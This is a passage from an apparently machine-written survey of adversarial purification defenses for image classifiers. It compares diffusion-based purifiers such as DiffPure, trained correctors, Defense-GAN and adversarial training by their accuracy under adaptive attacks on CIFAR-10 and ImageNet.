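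Such a model can produce a picture in two to four steps, or even one. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) uses this kind of model for purification. It works on a compressed version of the picture and trains only a small set of added weights, which reduces the computation needed for distillation. *DBLP* (2025) changes the training path to run from adversarial noise to the clean picture. This fits the training more closely to the task, but makes the method less independent of particular attacks than DiffPure.

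Fast purifiers are also easier to attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers to unstable gradients, high memory use and randomness. The first two are much less of a problem when the purifier uses a single step. Lee and Kim found that using more denoising steps could make a purifier more robust, which suggests that using fewer can make it less so. They also attacked DISCO, a trained corrector from 2022 that predicts clean colours from local features. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.2% under an attack that skipped the corrector's gradient and 0% under one that used it.

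### The four approaches compared

The table uses a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet unless otherwise noted. DiffPure and adversarial training both use WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-50-2 on ImageNet. The adversarial training figures come from comparisons by Lee and Kim and by Nie and colleagues, and the adversarially trained classifiers date from 2020 and 2021.

| | Trained correctors | Defense-GAN | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
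|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | attacked pictures and their originals | clean pictures | clean pictures | labeled pictures, attacked during training |
| Cost per picture | one pass (3.5 ms on CIFAR-10) | a search (3,750 ms on CIFAR-10) | up to 100 denoising steps per run | none beyond the classifier |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 89.7% (APE-GAN) | 44% | 89.1% for one run, 91.0% for a vote | 88.8% |
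| Adaptive attack, CIFAR-10 | 0% (DISCO) | 3% (on MNIST, with a different limit) | 10.2–17.2% if all 10 runs must be right, 38.3–39.5% for a vote | 66.1% |
| Clean accuracy, ImageNet | 76.2% (guided denoiser) | – | 74.2% for one run, 77.0% for a vote | 68.5% |
| Adaptive attack, ImageNet | 0% (guided denoiser) | – | 12.1% if all 8 runs must be right, 29.7% for a vote | 39.3% |

An adversarially trained classifier gives the same answer every time, so its accuracy does not depend on the number of runs counted in the test. On CIFAR-10, it is about as accurate as DiffPure on clean images and at least 26 points more accurate under attack. On ImageNet, DiffPure with a vote is 8.5 points more accurate on clean images but 9.6 points less accurate under attack.

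Lee and Kim found that adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier lowers its accuracy under attack. One such classifier scored 69.0% under attack on CIFAR-10 by itself, 58.2% behind a purifier with 100 noise steps, and 53.0% with 200. Nie and colleagues had reported an improvement, but Lee and Kim used better gradients in their attack.
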